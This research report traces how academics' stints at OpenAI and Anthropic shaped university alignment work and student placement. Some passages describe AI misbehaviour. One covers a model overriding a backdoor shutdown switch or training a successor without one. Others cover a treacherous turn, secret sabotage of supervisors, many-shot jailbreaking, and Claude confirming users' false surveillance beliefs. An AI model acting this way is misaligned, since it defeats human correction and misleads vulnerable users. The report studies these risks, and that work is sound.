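Aaronson's group at UT Austin looks for problems in theoretical computer science whose solutions would help with alignment. Grosse's research on attribution needed Anthropic's models, but a theorist can do this work with pen and paper, so Aaronson's two years at OpenAI could only have contributed ideas and contacts to it.

### The group in Austin

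Coefficient Giving recommended $1.65 million over three years for the group's research, according to Good Ventures, which provides much of Coefficient Giving's money. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* dates the grant to May 2025. In his announcement that spring, *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson wrote that he already had two PhD students and several undergraduates working in this direction. They would study some of the topics he had thought about at OpenAI, including interpretability and how models behave on inputs unlike their training data. He also wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" where anyone in alignment could bring a theory problem.

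By October 2025, Aaronson was recruiting more PhD students and at least one postdoc for a two-year fellowship starting in fall 2026. In February 2026, he invited the public to hear Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone (Aaronson, 2026, *Archive for February, 2026*).

Suitable problems have been hard to find. In his October 2025 talk, Aaronson said that nearly all recent progress in alignment had come from trying things out, and that after a few years he still had a collection of separate problems rather than a systematic answer to what theorists could do. He continues because a method with no theory behind it might stop working against a system far more capable than any researchers had tested. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had used a similar argument to recruit him.

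### Debate and interactive proofs

Debate was the idea that most excited OpenAI's alignment team when it recruited Aaronson in 2022. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, who may know much less than either of them. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. Christiano, who had helped start the team, saw a resemblance to interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions an all-powerful prover who may be lying.

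A theorem from 1990, IP = PSPACE, established that two classes of problems are the same. IP contains the problems that such a verifier can settle this way with high confidence. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In his interview with Filan, Aaronson gave the example of an alien that beats everyone at chess. If white can always force a win, the alien could convince people who don't trust it of this by answering a short series of questions.

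The proof works by turning logic into algebra. Suppose a prover claims that "*x* or *y*" is true for three of the four ways to set *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. The expression *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, so its four values should add up to 3. The two sides agree to keep only remainders after division by 101, and then proceed as follows:

1. The prover adds up the expression for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends the result, *x* + 1. The verifier tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
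2. The verifier picks a random *x* from 0 to 100, such as 5. The prover's formula gives 6, so the expression with *x* = 5 should add up to 6 over the two values of *y*.
3. The prover sends that expression, 5 − 4*y*. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which do add up to 6.
4. The verifier picks a random *y*, such as 7, and calculates *x* + *y* − *xy* directly. Both this and the prover's formula give −23, so the verifier accepts.

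A prover who claimed that all four settings worked would have to send a different formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula could match the true one for at most one of the 101 values of *x*. For any other value, the prover must defend a new false claim, with the same small chance of success. The prover gets away with the lie at most about 2 percent of the time, and the verifier can make that chance as small as needed by using larger numbers. With 100 variables, checking every setting would take 2^100 calculations, but the conversation would take only 100 rounds. Games such as chess need further steps but use the same main trick.

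All of this requires a formula for the claim. The rules of chess define exactly what winning means, but nobody has a formula for whether an AI system will treat people well. Aaronson suggested that finding one might be 90 percent of the problem. A debate with a human judge can go ahead without a formula, but then the theorem no longer guarantees that a lie will fail. Aaronson told Filan that he never managed to make the resemblance more than an analogy. In their weekly calls, Sutskever kept asking Aaronson for a complexity-theoretic definition of goodness, and Aaronson had little progress to report.

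Before he started the job, Aaronson had noticed another mismatch, which is that the gap between finding a solution and checking one is much smaller in machine learning than in complexity theory. Complexity theorists believe that for some problems finding a solution is exponentially harder than checking one, whereas producing a picture of a cat is harder than recognizing one by a much smaller margin. A weak judge may therefore have less of an advantage over a strong AI system than the theorems suggest. In late 2025 he still hoped to do something with debate, but the group's most concrete result came from interpretability.

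### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11 percent of the digits of π instead of 10, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. Eric Neyman made this idea precise in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The center, known as ARC, is a Berkeley nonprofit that Christiano founded.

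ARC's version concerns reversible circuits with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random reversible function each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. Such a function should have about 1,024 of these cases, and the chance that it has none is about e^−1,024, or less than 1 in 10^444.

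Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for instance, turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that accounts for it, and that a short string of advice can point this structure out. Formally, there should be a fast verifier that takes a circuit and an advice string and meets two conditions:

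- For every circuit with the property, the verifier accepts some string of polynomial length.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, the verifier accepts no string at all.

An accepted string would show that a circuit has some unusual structure that makes the property plausible, but it would not prove that the circuit has the property. If a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, its chance of having the property rises from almost nothing to about 37 percent. The verifier must accept every such circuit that has the property, and if it does so because of the unchanged bits, it will also accept the circuits of this kind that lack the property.

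This tolerance for error makes the conjecture much easier to believe. If the second condition covered all circuits without the property instead of 99 percent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean every problem of this general kind that has no solution also has a short proof that it has none, which most complexity theorists doubt.

ARC's researchers care about the conjecture because a trained neural network also has a surprising property, in that it predicts its training data far better than a random network would. They want explanations that a computer can use to detect anomalies or estimate the risk of rare failures, even if no person can understand them. They wrote that if the conjecture is false, they might lose faith that such explanations exist and might change their research direction.

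The evidence so far is thin. Neyman reported that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the structure made it obvious why the circuits had the property. That is encouraging, but a large circuit has far more room for obscure reasons. Aaronson suspects that when a network has such a property, the reason will usually be one that nobody can decipher. He likes the problem because either answer would be new evidence about the prospects for interpretability.

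### Which random networks make the question meaningful

For neural networks, Aaronson describes the problem as using a network's weights to tell two cases apart. In the first, the weights are random. In the second, every possible input makes at least one output positive. All-negative outputs represent a disaster, such as an AI system deciding to kill everyone. A single input that leads to disaster rules out the second case. The conjecture is that a short piece of evidence can also show, with perhaps 99 percent confidence, that a network belongs to the second case and not the first.

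The question makes sense only if a random network behaves like a random function. Many deep random circuits of the ordinary kind give the same answer to every input, so a constant answer is no coincidence. ARC had chosen reversible circuits partly to avoid this problem. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out which random neural networks also avoid it. John Dunbar was an undergraduate at UT Austin, and the grant supported the research.

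Each neuron in their networks adds up its inputs with random weights and applies an activation function σ to the total. Suppose two inputs go through the same network, and their totals at one layer have correlation *k*. If the weights are scaled to keep the variance of the totals at 1, the correlation at the next layer is

*C*(*k*) = E[σ(*z*₁)σ(*z*₂)] / E[σ(*z*)²]

Here E means the average, *z* is a standard normal variable, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are two such variables with correlation *k*. When *k* is 0, the numerator is the square of σ's mean, so if that mean isn't zero, even unrelated inputs start to look alike.

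Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, for any nonlinear σ, applying *C* repeatedly takes every starting correlation between −1 and 1 to the same final value. That value is 0 exactly when σ has a mean of zero. A linear function such as σ(*z*) = *z* also has a mean of zero but leaves the correlation unchanged from layer to layer.

The common activation function ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Its mean is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so it fails the test. Subtracting that mean from ReLU fixes the problem, as the correlations for two inputs that start at 0.5 show:

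| Activation function | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU minus 1/√(2π) | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

In a very deep random ReLU network, almost every input gives nearly the same output, and that output is rarely all negative. Most random networks would then never produce this disastrous all-negative output, so its absence would not be a coincidence that needs explaining. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, avoids this problem without any adjustment because its positive and negative values cancel.

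Two of the examples in Aaronson's blog version of the talk are wrong. He subtracts 1/√π from ReLU, which leaves a mean of about −0.17 instead of zero. He lists the usual sigmoid as having a mean of zero, but the logistic sigmoid runs from 0 to 1 and has a mean of 1/2. He may have been thinking of tanh, which has the same shape. The paper gives the correct constant and uses tanh.

The paper's formal conjecture appears to contain a different mistake. It gives the network *n* outputs and considers 2^*n* inputs. Each input has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of producing only negative outputs, so if the network behaves like a random function, about 37 percent of random networks will have no such input. The verifier cannot accept all of these and still reject 99 percent of random networks, as the conjecture requires. In the talk, Aaronson used 2*n* input bits, which makes networks with no such input extremely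 rare.

The theorem has limits even with these corrections. For most activation functions, the network's width has to grow exponentially with its depth, and the proof relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width. Dunbar and Aaronson showed only that the dependence between outputs shrinks polynomially, while for random reversible circuits it shrinks exponentially. They took no position on whether the conjecture is true. Their result makes it possible to ask ARC's question about neural networks, but the networks it covers are untrained, and the models that worry safety researchers have been trained extensively.

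The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has meanwhile turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling. Its researchers try to estimate a network's average behavior from its weights better than they could by running the network on random inputs. ARC has also helped launch a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, so the kind of network Dunbar and Aaronson studied is still relevant to its work.

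### A short digest of training

Influence functions require the training data as well as the finished model. Neyman asked Aaronson, more generally, whether a short digest of the training process could be as useful as the full record. If so, a company might keep the digest for inspectors and discard the rest.

In the mathematical version, *x* is everything that went into training, including any random choices, and *f*(*x*) is the finished model. The model is *n* bits long and *x* is much longer, perhaps *n*² bits. Some facts depend only on the model but may be easy to compute only with *x* as well. Neyman asks whether there is always a digest, roughly as short as the model, that is easy to compute from *x* and makes those facts easy to compute.

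Aaronson proposed a possible counterexample based on RSA, a widely used encryption method. The "model" is the remainder when *b*^*x* is divided by *N*, where *N* is the product of two large primes and *b* is a chosen base. Someone who has *x* can also quickly find the corresponding remainder for *c*^*x*, where *c* is another base, but there is no known quick way to find it from the model alone.

A short digest does exist, because the remainders repeat in a cycle. If *N* is 33, or 3 × 11, they repeat whenever the exponent grows by 2 × 10, or 20. If *x* is 1,234,567, its remainder after division by 20 is 7, and 7 is all anyone needs to remember. When divided by 33, both 2^*x* and 2^7 leave a remainder of 29, and both 5^*x* and 5^7 leave 14. But finding this digest requires knowing the length of the cycle, which requires knowing the two primes. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an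 ordinary computer when *N* has many hundreds of digits.

This is not yet a proof, because some other digest might work without the primes. The example would also fail against a large quantum computer, which could find the primes. Even a proven counterexample would show only that some processes have no useful digest. Training a real model may still have one, even if the function Aaronson borrowed from cryptography does not.

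### What came from OpenAI and what came from ARC

The no-coincidence conjecture and the digest question both came from ARC, not OpenAI, and Aaronson's connection to Christiano is much older than his lab role. ARC published the conjecture for anyone to work on, so a university theorist could have found it without a job at a lab. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* was already building on it in March 2025.

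Working at OpenAI may have made Aaronson more likely to take up heuristic arguments, since Christiano was sending him drafts on related questions while Aaronson worked there. In 2023 Aaronson told Filan that he would love to think about formalizing heuristic arguments even if they had nothing to do with AI, but he was less sure than Christiano that an answer would help with alignment. He had already listed the complexity of explaining a network's output as a possible project in June 2022, after a week of meetings with AI safety researchers and before his first day at OpenAI. The recruitment may therefore have influenced his choice of problems as much as the job did.

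The group's interest in cryptographic backdoors is more closely linked to his time at OpenAI. During his leave, he considered using a backdoor as an off switch. A secret input would make a dangerous model shut down, and the backdoor would be hidden so well in the weights that even the model could not find it. He was building on the 2022 paper that Zamir co-wrote, which treated backdoors as a threat.

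By October 2025 he was putting more weight on the fact that a hidden switch may not be permanent. A model could add a rule that overrides any shutdown command, or train a successor that has no switch. He now wants to define a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up abilities useful to its goals. Gunn, Christ and Neekon Vafa have also pointed out technical problems with the 2022 paper. The off switch is a good candidate for something he brought back, since he developed the idea during his leave and took the question to Austin. This isn't certain, because two of his former MIT colleagues co-wrote the 2022 paper and he might have read it anyway.

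UT Austin would have had alignment research without Aaronson. In December 2024, five months before his grant, the same funder gave $885,000 for AI safety work there under Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin*. The university's AI+Human Objectives Initiative also received an alignment grant in November 2025, according to UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes*. Its leaders are a linguist, a philosopher and a computer scientist. Aaronson's group added complexity theory, which these other projects probably would not have supplied. Dunbar and Aaronson's paper probably depended on that group, although the paper's question came from ARC.

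## From safety evaluations to the study of institutions after AGI

At Anthropic, Duvenaud's team tested whether a model could secretly undermine the people who use and supervise it. In January 2025, three months after he left, he and five co-authors published a paper on a danger that such tests would not detect. They argued that economies and states might stop serving people even if every AI system did what its users wanted.

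### Why he changed subject

Duvenaud explained the change in his AXRP (2025) interview, which Filan recorded in the week the sabbatical ended. Tenure and an established reputation gave him a lot of freedom, and he wanted to use it to work on questions that researchers otherwise had little incentive to study. When he joined Anthropic, alignment research there was small and experimental. By the time he left, he thought plenty of people with good judgment and technical skill were doing it. He saw that growth from within Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he worked during his sabbatical, according to Forethought, a research organization that interviewed him for its podcast.

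He took up a question he had been asking people in technical safety for years, since before he joined Anthropic: what was their plan if they succeeded? Suppose they built AGI, avoided any catastrophe, and everyone then lost their jobs. Civilization would no longer need people and would have an incentive to marginalize them. By his own account, working at the lab changed his view of where another researcher was most useful.

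In an online comment, Duvenaud wrote that he still thought the risk of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power, was underfunded in absolute terms. He added that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline".

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "alignment" to institutions as well as AI systems. An economy is aligned to the degree it gives people what they want. People keep it aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting, strikes and boycotts, but Kulveit and his co-authors think it matters more that institutions can't run without people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for work has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Shops sell what people want because people have money to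 spend, which most of them have because they can do useful work.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and if a government treats them badly enough, its own army may refuse to obey. Culture has needed people too, because an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Duvenaud cited the Cathars, a Christian sect that he said rejected violence and sex.

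Kulveit and colleagues argue that the right to vote may not protect citizens of a democracy who have lost their jobs, because formal rights depend on the state's need for its citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would lose little by ignoring voters, and automated police would not refuse an order to break up a protest. They compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their people. The comparison gives their argument only modest support, because a rich democracy would start with established courts and elections, which many oil states lacked when they began earning oil income.

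### When AI does most of the work

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete eventually at nearly all mental work. A human expert needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. Rising wages would not disprove this, because wages in the paper's simplified model grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

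Economists usually object that there will always be some work worth paying people for, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system can write 10 reports or check 20 invoices in an hour, and a person can write one report or check 10 invoices. The AI is better at both, but checking an invoice takes it as long as writing half a report, while it takes the person only as long as writing a tenth of one. The person and the AI's owner can both gain if the person checks the invoices and the AI writes the reports.

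Duvenaud accepts the principle but expects the trouble of employing people to cancel the gain, much as firms would not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. The cost of running the AI also limits the wage. In the example, an hour of the person's checking saves half an hour of the AI's time, so if running another copy of the AI costs a dollar an hour, no employer will pay the person more than 50 cents an hour. Comparative advantage means people can find work at some wage, but they may not be able to live on it.

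Losing that wage would matter less if people owned the AI systems and lived on the profits, as both Filan and Wiblin suggested. Duvenaud replied that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Owners who produce nothing also depend on others to respect their property. He conceded to Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep a small share forever.

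That concession matters because a small share of a vastly larger economy could still make everyone rich. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

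Wiblin doubted that the second outcome would follow. He said people could reserve part of the Earth for themselves, and AI systems would lose little because they would have the rest of the solar system. Duvenaud asked who would make that agreement on everyone's behalf. Monkeys in a forest beside a growing city might survive if one government protected the forest, he said, but without one, each neighbour would have a reason to take the next plot. He concluded that only strong global coordination could make a good outcome last, but that frightened him too, because people might be stuck with any mistake.

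*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption in such scenarios, that AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might interrupt that progress, either by cutting the consumer spending that helps pay for AI or by provoking a political backlash. Kulveit and colleagues would expect a backlash in one country to fail, because countries that held AI back would fall behind those that didn't.

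### Whether institutions can check one another

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that if the economy stopped serving people, governments might still regulate it, and public opinion might still restrain governments. They answer that influence between institutions can work in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape policy and public attitudes. Governments eventually restricted smoking, so this example shows only that checks can be slow. It is harder to know whether they would work at all if the voters pressing for them no longer had any economic power.

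Their second answer is that rescuing one institution can weaken another. Taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income would solve the immediate problem of lost wages, but it would make citizens dependent on a government that no longer relied on them for revenue. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people in this position might become full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead. Governments would then have a reason to limit their citizens' power.

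The same thing could happen if a state controlled the media to protect people from manipulative AI content, because it would also gain power over what citizens knew about the state. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, including ways to measure human influence, limits on what AI may own, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs, the greater the incentive to get around it.

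### Whether aligned AI would be enough

An AI system that really served its user's interests could warn of all this and help people organize against it. Duvenaud called this the biggest reason for hope, but gave two reasons why it might fail. First, people can all see a bad outcome coming and still be unable to prevent it, as before a world war. Second, giving every creator a loyal AI adviser would not change the incentive to make clickbait. Its makers know what they are doing, and many viewers regret the time they spend on it, but anyone who makes something better loses viewers.

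The other problem is that governments might not let citizens have fully loyal AI. A system that helped its user plan a very effective protest would threaten whoever was in power, so the public might get only restricted versions. Duvenaud has done related practical work as an adviser to Workshop Labs, a start-up that developed privately hosted models aligned with their users.

Better advice would help people coordinate, while fiercer competition would push them aside. Duvenaud told Wiblin it was not at all clear which effect would be stronger, and the whole argument depends on that. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that aligning individual AI systems does not guarantee that institutions will keep serving people. They give much less support for the claim that institutions would fail even if nearly everyone had an aligned system.

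### The post-AGI workshops

Duvenaud is now trying to build a research field around these questions. According to his CV, in 2024 he became the first holder of a chair at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society. The chair came with 500,000 Canadian dollars. The institute also supported Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria, a workshop he and colleagues held on July 14, 2025.

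The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarizes 13 talks and lists none of the speakers as working for a frontier lab. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, argued that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI policy research group, replied with a model from evolutionary game theory. He found stable outcomes in which citizens keep their welfare under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. If he is right, competition does not always harm citizens in the way the disempowerment argument requires, and the number of competitors could matter a great deal.

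Afterwards Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible scenario in which AGI arrives and human interests are still respected. He wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. He had hoped the workshop would make people realize how little planning there was, but worried it would instead "make it seem like experts are calmly handling the situation".

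*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) announced a second meeting for December 3 in San Diego, on the first day of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The frontier labs were more visible in its programme. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* listed an early line-up of 12 people. Three worked at Google DeepMind, two of whom also held university posts, and one worked at Anthropic. The others included economists and philosophers.

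The third workshop was in Berkeley on May 23 and 24, 2026. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* set out three themes: how political systems could adapt when they no longer need people, what roles AI systems might take in society, and where their values would come from. Christiano was due to speak on "A typical, reasonably-good future", a topic close to the positive vision that Duvenaud had found missing the year before. David Krueger, another author of the disempowerment paper, was to discuss how a pause in AGI development might work.

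### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Duvenaud's next paper on disempowerment, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), was about individuals. It analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support clearing a forest might wrongly believe that it is scrubland, be pressured into caring less about it, or send an AI-written comment that misstates their view.

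A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, along with those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on the AI, and treating it as an authority.
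3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret.
4. The researchers grouped similar conversations and had a language model summarize each group, which let them study patterns without exposing anyone's messages.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe harm, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. In a typical severe case, Claude assured users that they were being spied on, as they suspected, and they built further beliefs on its answers. Claude agreed with something the user already believed more often than it made something up. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability.

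Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values appeared in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret something don't come back to tell Claude.

The risk varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the harms, compared with less than 1 percent of conversations on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

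Opus's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a "moderate" rating and a "severe" rating as agreement. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially around June 2025. The cause is unclear, because the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Users rated conversations with this potential higher than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know they had been misled. Ratings were much lower when users had acted against their values.

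That could be a problem for training, which often uses a preference model to predict which answer people would like best. The researchers used Claude to help write 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then sampled 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that Anthropic's standard preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. On this test, ordinary training would neither worsen the problem nor remove it.

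The study does not test whether institutions will stop serving people, but Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual disempowerment could contribute to that. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone before AI replaces anyone entirely. If the work people do with AI expresses human values less faithfully, economic and cultural life could start to drift from those values then. But the researchers also say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much individual disempowerment, so low rates in Claude's conversations would not refute the larger argument.

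### Anthropic's part in the research

The usage study relied on Anthropic's data and staff. Mrinank Sharma, who worked there, designed and ran all the experimental analysis and wrote most of the paper. Miles McCain, also at Anthropic, helped with the technical work. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who listed Toronto as an affiliation, supervised the project and helped with the writing and framing. Outsiders can't access the conversations, but Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that other companies or researchers could run the same analysis elsewhere.

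Duvenaud already knew Sharma from his time at Anthropic. Both co-wrote the papers on flattery and on ways around safeguards that appear on Duvenaud's publication list for 2024. A professor who had never worked at Anthropic might have proposed the same study, but would have had to find someone inside to run it. Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team according to VKTR's *A World in Peril*, has since resigned, as he described in *Why I Left Anthropic*, so the connection may not last.

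Anthropic had much less influence on the 2025 argument. None of the paper's six authors listed a frontier lab as an affiliation. Kulveit and Douglas were joint first authors, and Duvenaud credits Kulveit with developing the part about culture. The paper cites earlier versions of the idea, including a 2019 essay in which Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe". The subject was not entirely new to Toronto either, since MacInnes had published in 2024 on how competition affects states' treatment of people. Duvenaud would probably have reached this question without the sabbatical, though perhaps later, because he saw at Anthropic how many capable people had taken up alignment.

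The research question therefore doesn't count as something Duvenaud brought back, but the working relationship behind the usage study has a better claim. Even so, the study's analysis took place at Anthropic, and Toronto contributed mainly supervision and ideas. Some of the influence went from the university to the lab, because two Anthropic researchers took up a concern that Duvenaud and his co-authors had developed outside it.

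## Students, hiring and mentoring links between universities and labs

Duvenaud already knew Sharma from Anthropic when they studied Claude's conversations together. Students can make similar contacts by working at a lab alongside a supervisor or by taking a job there after a PhD. If students keep moving from one professor's group or course to the same lab more often than ordinary hiring would explain, that is a placement pipeline.

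If a professor's lab role created a hiring pipeline, the professor's students should join that lab at a higher rate than students from comparable groups, and that rate should have risen after the role began. A high rate alone could mean that the lab had always favored hiring from the professor's group, perhaps for the same reasons it wanted the professor.

### How many AI PhDs go into industry anyway

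Most new AI PhDs take jobs at companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers 442 people who earned AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024 and went into industry, academia or government. Of these, 288 (65 percent) went into industry. The share is 63 percent if the total also includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.

Industry's share peaked at 77 percent in 2022. Since then, the number of graduates joining companies has barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number entering academia has risen from 79 to 145. A group that sends six or seven of every ten graduates to companies is therefore ordinary.

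These figures cover every kind of company, so they don't show how often AI graduates usually join OpenAI or Anthropic. Even with that rate, small groups would be hard to judge. If one in ten AI graduates joined a particular lab, about seven of every hundred groups with ten graduates each would send it three or more people by chance alone.

Strong groups also send many people to frontier labs when their professor has no safety role there. Stanford's IRIS Lab works on robot learning, and its leader is not one of the seven professors. Of the first ten former PhD students listed on the lab's *Lab Members* page, three work at Google DeepMind, one works at OpenAI, and the other six work at or founded other companies.

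The same is true of safety jobs. Sam Toyer, a PhD student of Stuart Russell at Berkeley from 2018 to 2024, joined OpenAI's model safety team, according to CHAI's *Sam Toyer*. Russell is one of the best-known academics in AI safety, so OpenAI had good reason to hire from his group anyway.

### Where the professors' students went

Six people whom Grosse, Madry or Bowman supervised have a documented destination.

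| Person | Supervisor | Destination | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juhan Bae | Grosse, Toronto | Anthropic, while a student | By 2023 |
| Cem Anil | Grosse, Toronto | Anthropic, while a student | By 2023 |
| Hadi Salman | Madry, MIT | OpenAI, research on language models and reasoning | June 2023 |
| Saachi Jain | Madry, MIT | OpenAI, head of the safety training team | Not given |
| Shibani Santurkar | Madry and Nir Shavit, MIT | Stanford, postdoc | Not given |
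| Shi Feng | Bowman and He He, NYU | George Washington University, assistant professor | After a postdoc that ended in 2024 |

Six people are too few to establish a rate, especially when the total number these professors supervised is unknown. The table probably also makes the links look stronger than they are, because searching for students who joined a supervisor's lab misses classmates who went elsewhere. Aaronson's group in Austin is too new to have much of a record. Barak's course brought researchers from three frontier labs to Harvard as guest speakers, which is a much weaker link than hiring students.

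Grosse's students have the clearest link to a lab role. In his December 2023 talk, Grosse said he was a visiting researcher at Anthropic and that Bae and Anil had been working there too. Both contributed to the influence function study. Bae's doctoral research was on the same methods, so he probably would not have done this work inside Anthropic without his supervisor there.

Anil also worked with Duvenaud, so both of Toronto's professors with roles at Anthropic worked with the same Toronto student on research for the company. Duvenaud's publication list names Anil as first author of *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), about an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Anil also co-wrote the paper on sabotage.

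Neither case shows that a student left the university for good. Bae was first author of the Toronto paper on training stages in May 2024, so his time at Anthropic may have been like a long internship. Such a stay can benefit a university because the student returns knowing what goes wrong with models too large for an academic group to train. But PhD students in machine learning often intern at companies, and Toronto had contacts at frontier labs before either professor joined one. Duvenaud had co-written a 2019 paper on generative models with Sutskever of OpenAI.

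It is unclear whether MIT's Madry or Salman, whom he supervised, joined OpenAI first. *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT*, a biography for a congressional hearing on March 8, 2023, mentions no post at OpenAI, and Madry's MIT page lists him as teaching an algorithms course that spring, so he probably started at OpenAI around the end of that term or later. Salman says he started in June 2023. He may have followed Madry, arrived just before him, or accepted an offer unrelated to Madry.

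Salman's experience would have interested OpenAI in any case. Before his PhD, he spent more than two years at Microsoft Research studying the robustness of deep learning, meaning how well a model performs when someone tampers with its inputs or conditions change. His 2023 thesis, *Towards ML Models That We Can Deploy Confidently* (dblp, *Hadi Salman*), was on a related subject. By August 2025 he was leading a team at OpenAI, according to LebNet (2025), a network of Lebanese technology professionals.

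Jain does not say when she joined OpenAI, but she co-wrote the deliberative alignment paper that Barak presented at Princeton in March 2025, so she had probably joined by then. She would have arrived after Madry, unless she moved almost as soon as she finished her last projects at MIT. Her team trains OpenAI's models to be safe and reliable, and she lists deception by models among its subjects. Toyer, Russell's former student, also co-wrote the deliberative alignment paper. OpenAI's safety staff evidently came from Russell's group as well as Madry's, although Russell had no role at OpenAI.

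OpenAI might have hired from Madry's group even without him, because the group's main subject already mattered to safety. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.43 million over three years for his research on adversarial robustness as a way to improve AI safety. Another student, Santurkar, whom Madry co-advised with Nir Shavit, went to Stanford as a postdoc. A count of first jobs would place her in academia even if she later moved to a lab, which is another reason to be careful with small totals.

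### The NYU Alignment Research Group

Bowman led a university group while working at Anthropic, so his case might show a pipeline between the two if one existed. According to an older version of his NYU page, his leave began in summer 2022, and he was spending most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic while still advising research at NYU.

The NYU Alignment Research Group runs experiments on language models to address longer-term concerns about very capable AI. Bowman led it from 2022 to 2024, but he was recruiting before his leave began. His advertisement for alignment jobs at NYU is dated May 9, 2022 on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors posts from the AI safety forum LessWrong. He may already have arranged to go to Anthropic by then, but nothing suggests that the company gave him the idea for the group. The group was new to NYU, but its link to his lab role is too weak to count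 it as something he brought back.

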